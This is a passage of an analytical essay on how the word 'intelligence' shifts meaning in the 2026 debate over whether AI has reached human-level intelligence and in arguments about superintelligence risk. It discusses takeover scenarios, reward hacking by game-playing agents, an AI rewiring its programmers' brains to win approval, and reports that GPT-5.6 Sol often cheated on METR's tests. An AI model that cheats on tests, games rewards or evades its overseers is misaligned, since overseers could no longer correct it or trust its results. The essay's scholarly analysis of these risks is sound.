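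Other experiments have varied how human an AI seems. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of imaginary products, one described in human terms and the other in plain ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product described in human terms. In the first of the two studies, when that description used words for thinking, such as "know" or "decide", people chose the product for their own use about 57% of the time. This effect is small and concerns a whole style of writing. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that 2,400 people in several countries found a more human-like chatbot more human, but no better at the things that matter for getting facts right. In the experiment with Morgan, the name, logo and typing effect were also combined, so their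 effects can't be separated.

Markus Langer and colleagues came closer to testing for equivocation in 2022. They described the same decision-making systems as "algorithms", "computer programs" or "artificial intelligence", among other terms, and found that the choice of term could affect how people rated the systems, including how much they trusted them. But "artificial intelligence" is the name of a technology, and people may associate it with many things besides being intelligent. To test for equivocation directly, researchers would have to call a system intelligent because of one ability and see whether people then expect it to have another.

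They could do so by showing everyone the same true record, such as a system that solved nine out of ten hard mathematical problems, and adding one of four endings at random:

1. Nothing.
2. "It is an impressive system."
3. "It is an intelligent system."
4. "It is an intelligent system, meaning that it is good at working out unfamiliar problems."

Participants would then predict how often the system gets easy sums right, how many kinds of office work it can do, and how often it responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. The researchers would pay them for accuracy. If predictions typically varied by about 25 points from person to person, 400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two groups.

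If the third group expected more than the second, the word would appear to raise expectations more than ordinary praise does. If the definition in the fourth version removed that difference, the word's ambiguity would be the likely cause. If all four groups made the same predictions, people would be drawing their conclusions from the mathematics itself, and changing the word would not help.

The same design could test the critics' version of the mistake. All participants would see a list of an AI system's silly errors, and some participants would also read that the system "is not intelligent". Everyone would then predict how well it does on hard problems.

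## The 2026 dispute over whether AI has human-level intelligence

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) claimed that it does. The subtitle was "The evidence is clear." Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen works in linguistics and computer science. Other academics soon replied in *Nature* and on blogs. Some disputed the facts, some used "intelligence" in a different sense, and some accepted the evidence but thought the conclusion didn't follow.

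### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, in which a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". This is general competence, with human abilities as the range. According to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California, they require both breadth, meaning abilities in areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They also list four things that general intelligence does not require:

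1. *Perfection.* Few people know everything even about their own subject.
2. *Universality.* Nobody can do every cognitive task, and an octopus can control eight arms independently, which we can't.
3. *Human likeness.* The human brain is only one way to build a mind.
4. *Superintelligence.* A system can match people without surpassing them.

They sort the evidence into three tiers and hold that the best models have reached the first two.

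| Tier | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make |

A March 2025 study provides evidence for the first tier. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual people.

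With the sense of each step marked, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do (*general competence*).
2. Current models converse like people, win olympiad medals and solve PhD-level problems (*largely abstract reasoning*).
3. We credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence than this.
4. So current models have general intelligence (*general competence*).

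The third step is true, but weak evidence is enough when we judge people because we already know so much about them. When a girl wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad, we don't test whether she can remember her new teacher's name the next day, because nearly everyone can. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Inferring from a medal that a machine can do "almost all cognitive tasks" therefore requires a premise linking the two, and that premise needs evidence from machines.

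Chen and colleagues are more convincing when they reject double standards. Many critics ask an AI to be flawless or to equal the best specialist in every field, a test no person could pass. A single model can now explain a lease, repair a program and plan a dinner, a range no AI system had ten years ago. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their admission that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. If "almost all" only means "a great many", few people would disagree with them.

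### Mistakes, bodies and slow learning

The article answers a series of objections, and the answers drew much of the criticism.

| Objection | Reply by Chen and colleagues | The disagreement is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently | Facts |
| Models have no bodies | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio | Whether the inference holds |
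| Models need far more data than children do | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year | Which sense is meant |
| Models don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi only answered questions | Which sense is meant |

The reply about mistakes works against anyone who thinks that an intelligent being never invents facts. But it doesn't show that models make things up as seldom as people do, or are as good at detecting when they might be doing it. A commenter on Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that her errors would probably match what she told you. The implied contrast with models is an empirical claim, and the reliability measurements mostly support it for models up to mid-2026. Another commenter, the philosopher Elisa Freschi, suspected a second equivocation, on "hallucination". In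 her view, a model hallucinates by picking the wrong statistical match, which a person doesn't do, so it makes kinds of mistakes that people don't.

The critics' strongest arguments concern whether general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues write that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent, or a brain kept alive in a vat. Will Conner replied that they are supposed to be discussing *general* intelligence, and that something might be intelligent without having it. Daniel Story argued that the alien might be brilliant but lack some abilities that people have, such as controlling movement, and so might lack general intelligence by the article's own definition. Story was also puzzled that Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias" after defining general intelligence by what humans can do.

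They could repair the argument by not counting movement as a cognitive task. Their example of Stephen Hawking supports this, since his illness took away most of his movement without making him any less intelligent. But Google DeepMind's framework counts producing movement as part of cognition. Conner also thought that people who raise the objection mean that a mind must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt, as Hawking did all his life, not that it must have limbs. Whether software can do this is a factual question, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it can, at least in small games.

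Nobody disputes the facts about slow learning. The two chess masters play equally well, and if intelligence means competence, only that matters. If it means efficiency in learning, as Chollet holds, the master who took a year has shown more intelligence, and the example supports the critics. Freschi had this second sense in mind when she contrasted the billions of pieces of data used to train a language model with the little that an infant hears.

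A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, connected the objection about goals to competence. The commenter argued that a general system must be able to work out what is worth doing, because in a really new situation nobody has said what the task is. Someone could test for this ability by leaving an AI in charge of a small shop for a month with no instruction except to look after it. Without the connection to competence, the objection would look like another dispute about words, since Legg and Hutter's definition, for instance, lets the environment supply the goals as rewards.

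The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to a different shift, from "general intelligence" to "AGI", because many people use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence" and the term makes them think of the robots in *Star Wars*. This is a fair warning to readers but a weak objection to Chen and colleagues, who explicitly say that they don't mean superintelligence. The post's better objection is that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the title question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

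### "Statistical approximation"

The best-known reply came from Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, who published a letter in *Nature* and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues confuse good performance on particular tasks with general intelligence.

This is a strong objection to the inference. Developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or very similar material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models stayed accurate when the researchers withheld key information, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A model that gets the diagnosis right without the information it should need is probably relying on something other than medical reasoning. Chen and colleagues accept that no single test is decisive but reply that evidence accumulates,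 which is true provided that the tests don't all share the same weakness.

Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. But how much a worker adds to the economy depends on much besides intelligence. For example, a brilliant immigrant without a work permit may add almost nothing.

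Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which used to mean robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments. They cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning. Later they argue that behaviour can't establish intelligence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons, for example, can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even new ones, without being able to reason flexibly about anything else. But Legg and Hutter's formula measures only behaviour, so it is hard to see how Quattrociocchi and colleagues can both appeal to that definition and require the right kind of process.

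They would do better to argue that a different process matters because it leads to different behaviour elsewhere, as one of their examples does. In an experiment on judging how reliable news sources are, models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. Here the difference in process shows up as a lack of freedom from error, and researchers can check whether newer models still behave this way.

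In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, the pharmacologist Vannacci (2026) argues that we can explain what language models do without appealing to intelligence, because we know that they work by predicting text, but that we have no such explanation of human thinking. In Vannacci's view, a model would have to do something that text prediction can't explain before we could call it intelligent. This inference seems to fail, because a chess program is good at chess even though its code fully explains its moves. If neuroscientists one day explained every thought by the firing of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. Saying that a model predicts text also explains very little about how it finds a particular proof, and Bergen says that researchers don't understand why their methods worked so well.

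### Maudlin's lookup table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the definition itself, arguing that intelligence can't consist in doing tasks. He used an example like Ned Block's machine, a table of replies large enough to do any task that people do through a keyboard. He wrote on Daily Nous that "no one would say such a system is in the least intelligent", although the people who filled in the table might be.

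Maudlin agrees that nobody could build such a table, but thinks this doesn't matter, because one possible example is enough to refute a definition. He is right if we share his intuition that the table isn't intelligent. Legg and Hutter don't, because they use "intelligence" in a different sense, to mean general competence, and the table has plenty of that.

Maudlin then makes the stronger claim that language models prove an unintelligent system with good outputs can be of a practical size. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is what he needed to show. A language model also can't be a lookup table, because it has no room to store a reply to every possible message. It must produce its replies in a way that needs less storage, though that may still not be what Maudlin calls intelligence.

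His better argument is that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, but also from knowing that they are people with brains like ours. He compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery store, where a glance is enough unless we know that someone has filled the shelves with imitations.

The same evidence can support different conclusions depending on how common fakes are. Suppose real apples always look real and wax ones look real half the time. In a shop where one apple in 1,000 is wax, an apple that looks real is real 99.95% of the time. In a shop where half are wax, the figure is 67%. So Maudlin can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same behaviour in a person and a machine, and Chen and colleagues are wrong if they regard every such difference as bias. But this argument is about whether the machine does *something like what we do*. We can judge whether it can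 do our tax return by looking at the returns it has done.

### Understanding

Critics who accept that a system performs well often add that it doesn't understand what it is doing. They are using "intelligent" in a fourth sense, which requires understanding. According to the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, the physicist Roger Penrose thinks that AI lacks consciousness and proposes to call it "artificial cleverness", because it copies the output of intelligence without the insight behind it. Tao's "artificial general cleverness" sounds similar but refers to a system's methods, such as trial and error, rather than consciousness.

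Meyer had already questioned this kind of criticism in a column called *Two Concepts of Intelligence*, and in the later post he challenges the critics. He asked several chatbots to translate a sentence meaning "he sees her" into English and explain the grammar. They correctly wrote "her" rather than "she", and explained why as a very good teacher might. Most native speakers also get the pronoun right, but few could explain it, and nobody thinks they are stupid. Meyer also thinks it is a mistake to conclude that AI is not intelligent because it works differently from us, and writes that by the same reasoning airliners don't fly, because they don't flap their wings.

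People mean different things by "understanding", and some of them are easy to test:

- *Being able to use an idea.* Someone who understands a bridge can say what would happen if a cable snapped. Chen and colleagues use this meaning when they argue that a model of the world is just the ability to answer such questions. It is part of competence.
- *Knowing the things that words stand for.* A person who has read everything about durian but never tasted one is missing something.
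- *Conscious insight.* This seems to be what Penrose means.

Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, gave an example on his blog that is close to the second meaning. He wrote that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges because they learn from written opinions, which sometimes leave out the judges' real reasons. Another commenter asked whether this showed ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. It probably shows ignorance, because a clever person who had read only the written opinions would make the same mistake.

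No score for abstract reasoning, general competence or freedom from error can settle whether a system has conscious insight. Two systems that always give the same answers would get the same score on every test, but Penrose could still hold that only one of them has insight. High scores would be evidence of insight if we knew that performing so well required it, but Penrose denies that it does. Low scores don't rule it out either, because a student who fully understands a proof can still lose marks by copying a sign wrongly.

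This is also a problem for Meyer, who asks critics for an experiment at which people succeed and machines fail. Some already exist, such as remembering a conversation from last week without keeping notes. But he would hardly accept that as proof that AI is not intelligent, since he also argues that mistakes prove nothing. Intelligent people make them too. Voltaire, for example, mocked the idea that fossils were the remains of ancient animals. Meyer's challenge is fair to critics who think that a lack of understanding limits what AI can do, because they should be able to name a task it will fail. It doesn't apply to those who think that understanding is something more than performance, since benchmark results can neither refute nor support their view.

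Meyer's reply to Searle's Chinese room has a similar weakness. He calls Searle's argument circular because anyone watching would conclude that the man in the room knows Chinese. But Searle imagines being the man, who would know from his own experience that he doesn't understand a word, whatever observers concluded.

### What has changed since February

Several factual claims in the dispute are now out of date. One commenter on Leiter Reports with a doctorate in AI wrote that there was no evidence that language models could produce original proofs and no reason to expect any. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed the existing AI proofs as recombinations of known techniques that solved fairly obscure problems. Since then, AI has disproved the unit distance conjecture and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

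If these proofs only recombine known techniques, as a critic can still maintain, then recombination is enough to settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics. We can therefore no longer infer what a system can't do from the claim that it only recombines. In mathematics, at least, AI has now reached the third tier, which Chen and colleagues didn't require.

The claim that models can't cope with novelty has also become much harder to defend now that the best ones have mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Language models have begun to control robots, though they still fail at many household tasks.

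All this strengthens the second step of the argument in *Nature* a great deal, and it narrows but doesn't close the gap between that step and the conclusion. GPT-6 Astra excelled at mathematics but did poorly on corporate tax questions. The disputes about meaning are unchanged. When a commenter asked Maudlin whether he would ever count a system as intelligent based on its results alone, he answered, "No, of course not."

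### "Welcome to the AGI era"

AI companies took up the question in the autumn. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang has a commercial interest in the matter, since Nvidia sells GPUs.

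Brockman didn't define AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once had legal force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer triggered anything in a contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

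Those who do define AGI mean different things by it:

| | What AGI means | Has AI reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Brockman: yes, in his personal view |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Does not claim so |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years |
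| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | Generality, at whatever level of skill | Yes, since the first large language models |

The last row comes from Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, which explains that generality and level of skill are separate questions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Many people now combine the two and use "AGI" to mean something both general and superhuman. Two people at the same company can therefore disagree about whether AGI exists even if they agree on what each model can do.

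Brockman's evidence included Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and its skill at using a computer to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark's games test only one part of intelligence, and that he was confident Astra could not do everything an eight-year-old can. The evidence supports him, since many eight-year-olds can spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed on a real robot at the time. But the definition in OpenAI's charter doesn't require an AI to match people at everything, so Walsh's example doesn't show that Brockman was wrong by that definition. A better objection is that games and form-filling are a small part of economically valuable work. ARC Prize had warned that a perfect score on its games would not prove AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life.

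Hassabis sets a stricter standard, but the test he proposes for it doesn't match his definition. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Passing would take extraordinary abstract reasoning, but almost everyone alive would fail, so human-level cognition can't require it. Passing also wouldn't show the full range of human abilities, since a system might derive general relativity and still be unable to remember what its user told it the day before.

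## Meanings of intelligence in arguments about superintelligence

Some researchers fear that a superintelligent AI would escape our control and wipe us out, even if nobody had designed it to. Some critics have accused them of using "intelligence" in two senses. Others reply that such an AI would be too intelligent to do something so stupid, but the meaning of "intelligent" can also shift within their argument.

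### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon set out the argument for this fear:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might wipe out humanity.

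The first premise draws on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than we can. Those machines could design better ones still, and people would soon fall far behind.

The second premise is the *orthogonality thesis*, Nick Bostrom's name for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI is not hostile to people, but it turns them and everything else into paperclips.

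Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but think they are true in different senses. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which Müller and Cannon call *general* intelligence. When he introduces the orthogonality thesis, he uses the word for *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at finding means to given ends. Both are kinds of general competence, but general intelligence as Müller and Cannon understand it includes judging whether a goal is worth having. They mark the two uses like this:

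1. People could realistically build superintelligent (*general*) AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence (*instrumental*) can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent (*general and instrumental*) AI poses an existential risk.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about different things. Müller and Cannon then try each sense in both places.

They think the second premise is no longer credible if both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is to have fun, and let the child win. An AI that exceeds us at everything should be able to do this too.

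If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt the first. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person but threatens nobody, because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. An AI that can step back far enough to notice its off switch seems more like the general. They ask why it would stop there, and imagine a superintelligent Go program to make the point:

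| Thoughts the program is supposed to have | Thoughts it supposedly doesn't have |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I can't win if I am turned off | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal |

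They find the line between the two columns arbitrary, and conclude that no single sense of "intelligence" makes both premises true. They don't conclude that AI is safe, since a system with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI that is extremely good at achieving goals has what it needs to take control. He can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, and this seems to include moral reasoning. A con man, for instance, needs a good idea of what his victims consider fair.

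Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a superintelligent AI might keep a terrible goal, and thought all of them implausible because people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström goes through the four:

| What might happen | Häggström's view |
|---|---|
| The AI can't reflect on its goals | No, because people can and it exceeds people |
| It can, but doesn't | It would often reflect on its instrumental goals, but it is unclear how often it would reflect on its final ones |
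| It reflects, but never revises its final goals | Nearly always true |
| It revises them, but doesn't act on the new ones | No, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

Most of the disagreement is about the third row. Suppose the paperclip AI considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for deciding which goal is better, and while it decides, its only goal is still to make paperclips. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal.

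The same standard can occasionally favour changing goals. Häggström imagines that the paperclip AI meets a more powerful AI that can read its program. The more powerful AI promises to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip AI changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the paperclip AI and every paperclip in sight if it refuses. The paperclip AI accepts because that way there will be more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, argues that such cases refute only a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. A weak version requires only that they can go together in some environment.

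The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a clever machine with the goal of making paperclips couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if the machine switched goals for that reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal.

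People do seem to change their final goals, for example when they lose their religion or become parents. Häggström suggests that this is partly because we don't know clearly what we want. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives two other answers in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* One is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, since some people starve themselves to death for a cause. The other is that AI systems may differ from us because of how developers make them. In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses what to reward and the system learns to get as much of it as it can. These methods can make a system very good at collecting nearly any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because it earned points.

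Dung admits that nobody knows whether this remains true of systems that can handle a wide range of real tasks. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that it doesn't hold for minds that evolved, because what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be so, but it isn't very reassuring, because an animal whose intelligence is closely tied to its needs can still harm others, as a fox does when it hunts for food.

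### If there are objective moral truths

Häggström thinks the Go program could have every thought in the table, in the sense that it could consider each one, but it wouldn't necessarily accept them. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "bad" just means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then it is also false that killing all humans is bad when the number of wins stays the same, so a more intelligent program would be less likely to believe that it is.

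Things would be different if some acts were bad whatever anyone wanted. Häggström leaves this possibility open, but points out that three things would have to be true for it to make a superintelligent AI behave well:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls this combination a "tall order". If it holds, the orthogonality thesis fails, but we still might not be safe. Suppose the moral truth is that there should be as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are probably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so a perfectly moral AI might replace us with something better at it.

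Häggström also describes an intermediate case that the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to him. As AIs reflected, their goals might settle into one of several stable sets, instead of staying where they began or all ending up the same. Developers would then need to give an AI initial goals close enough to a good set.

Dung doubts that the third condition is very reassuring. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of the philosophers who specialize in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards *internalism*. In its strong form, this is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. But this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists accept that an ethics professor could write excellent papers without caring at all about behaving well, but they would deny that she meant what she wrote. They could say the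 same about an AI that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but the AI would still have killed everyone.

### Is the argument valid?

Müller and Cannon are right that the argument is invalid as they interpret it, but we can use "superintelligent" in one sense throughout. Let it mean far better than people at achieving goals in nearly all kinds of situations, including those that require understanding people and their morals. The first premise is about as plausible as before, because such an AI would be very hard to control. The second premise is now that such an AI could have more or less any final goal. There is no longer an equivocation, and the remaining objection is that the second premise may be false.

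Müller and Cannon doubt it because they take the orthogonality thesis to deny any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Häggström and Dung read the thesis more accurately, as a claim about which goals an agent can have, not about what it can think about. Refuting the thesis would require showing that reflection leads nearly every highly intelligent agent away from dangerous goals. The human case doesn't show this, since some clever people have reflected at length and then devoted their lives to conquest.

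The orthogonality thesis, however, is only that a very intelligent AI *could* have a terrible goal, which leaves open how likely that is. Similarly, anyone can own a large house in principle, but people who do are usually rich. The name encourages a stronger reading because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Inferring "its goals will almost certainly be bad" from "any goal is possible" is a second equivocation, this time on "orthogonal". Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), note that the thesis is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and good behaviour. They report that more capable AI models tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training.

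Häggström points out that the conclusion is only that there is a *risk*, and any probability above zero is a risk. If there is a 25% chance that objective morality would save us, and otherwise a 10% chance of disaster, the overall chance of disaster is still 7.5%. This defends the conclusion as stated, but a risk in this sense could be as small as one in a trillion. Häggström thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years is around 10%, but he bases that figure on a book-length case, not on these two premises.

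### "Too smart to blunder"

In many stories about dangerous AI, a system follows an instruction with disastrous results. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls such stories "self-refuting" in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). They assume an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request, and engineers clever enough to build it but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. Pinker argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals.

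Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, makes a similar argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent climate system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by killing everyone. Mitchell replies that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgement, and that these would restrain the machine. On her view, an AI's goals would develop with the rest of its intelligence as it took part in human society, and nobody could simply insert them.

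A short version of the argument, with the senses marked, is this:

1. An AI that could overpower us would be highly intelligent (*general competence*).
2. The highly intelligent (*freedom from error*) don't make terrible mistakes about what people want.
3. So an AI that could overpower us wouldn't do anything terrible to us.

Moving from competence to freedom from error requires a linking premise, and a plausible one is that an AI that often misunderstood people would find it hard to outwit them. The bigger gap in the argument is that not all harm results from mistakes. A taxi driver who takes you to the wrong airport has misunderstood you, but one who takes the longest route to run up the fare knows exactly where you want to go. Greater intelligence would help the first driver take you to the right place, but it would also help the second overcharge you.

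Pinker himself makes this distinction earlier in the same article, where he argues that a superintelligent AI needn't want to dominate us because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". His argument, which is very close to the orthogonality thesis, also implies that such an AI needn't want to keep towns dry. It could be excellent at balancing its own goals and still flood the town, because none of those goals involves the people who live there.

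Mitchell's claim is harder to dismiss, because she thinks that values and intelligence are inseparable, though she admits that she can't prove it. Even if she is right, the values needn't be kind, since some very intelligent people are cruel and also have the common sense to avoid getting caught.

### The nanny and the genie

Loosemore (2014) makes a more careful argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He starts from an exchange about an AI that has learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Bill Hibbard replied that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face.

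Loosemore adds that any real AI would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague, its information is incomplete, and it has to stop searching for better answers at some point. Suppose it decides on the dopamine drip, and its programmers tell it that this is an example of such an error. The scenario requires the AI to dismiss this warning and treat its conclusion as beyond doubt, even though it knows that its conclusions are fallible. Loosemore thinks that no coherent mind could do both, and that the AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

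Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He argued that an AI may know what its programmers meant without having the goal of doing it, because learning their intentions doesn't by itself change its goals. Similarly, people who know that we evolved to like sweet things because our ancestors needed the energy still drink diet cola, which provides almost none.

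Which of them is right depends on the AI's goal. If its goal is to do what the programmers intended, the drip is a mistake by its own standards and their protest is excellent evidence of that, so Loosemore's argument works. If its goal is to raise the level of a certain chemical in human brains, the drip is not a mistake, and the AI learns from the protest only that the programmers wanted something else. It can doubt whether the drip is the most effective method without doubting what its goal is.

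The same distinction applies to safeguards. Yudkowsky worried that an AI designed to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore finds this odd, because an AI that has to check with its programmers before acting should ask them before it operates on them. His objection holds if the AI follows a rule to ask first. If the AI is instead trying to get as much approval as possible, it may get more by rewiring their brains than by asking.

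Loosemore also objects that Legg and Hutter replaced the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" with a technical one, which lets people describe a fanatical machine as intelligent. He is entitled to use the ordinary meaning, but even if we agree not to call the nanny intelligent, we still have to find out whether anyone could build it.

Bensinger also argued that programmers have to give an AI its first goals before it is clever enough to understand what they really want. By the time it understands, it may have no reason to adopt better ones. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* accepts this for an AI that might suddenly become much cleverer during training, but argues that today's neural networks don't seem to improve so abruptly below human level. A language model learns a great deal about what people mean before it is very dangerous, so developers can use that understanding when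 they shape its goals. This gives Mitchell's view more support than it had when people mostly imagined machines with goals written by hand.

It can be hard to tell which problem a real system has. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests, but the cheating alone doesn't show whether it misunderstood what the testers wanted or pursued a high score regardless of their intentions. Clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would do little to stop a model that disregards them.

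The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a separate difficulty in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Even if a superintelligent AI wanted to follow our instructions, we might not be able to give it sensible ones. If ants could give orders to people, they might ask for sugar, but they wouldn't know how to express a view on where to build a motorway.

### Do people expect clever machines to be kind?

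Myers and Everett ran nine studies, with 3,895 participants, to test whether ordinary people connect intelligence with morality. In one study, people read that a scientific breakthrough had raised the intelligence of either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI from very low to superhuman. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of morality rose by about 1.1 points for the AI and 0.2 for Tom.

In later studies, Myers and Everett told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the person or AI was working towards. People still expected a more intelligent AI to understand morality better, which is reasonable, but they also expected it to care more about fairness, helping others and avoiding harm. Defining the word didn't prevent this second inference. It may have weakened it, but the studies didn't compare people who had read the definition with people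 who hadn't. A more intelligent AI also seemed more trustworthy to participants, though it seemed more dangerous in some studies and less dangerous in others.

### Superhuman is not all-knowing

People also slip from "it reasons far better than we do" to "it would know everything" or "it could do anything" when they assume that a superintelligent AI could find a way round any obstacle simply because it is superintelligent.

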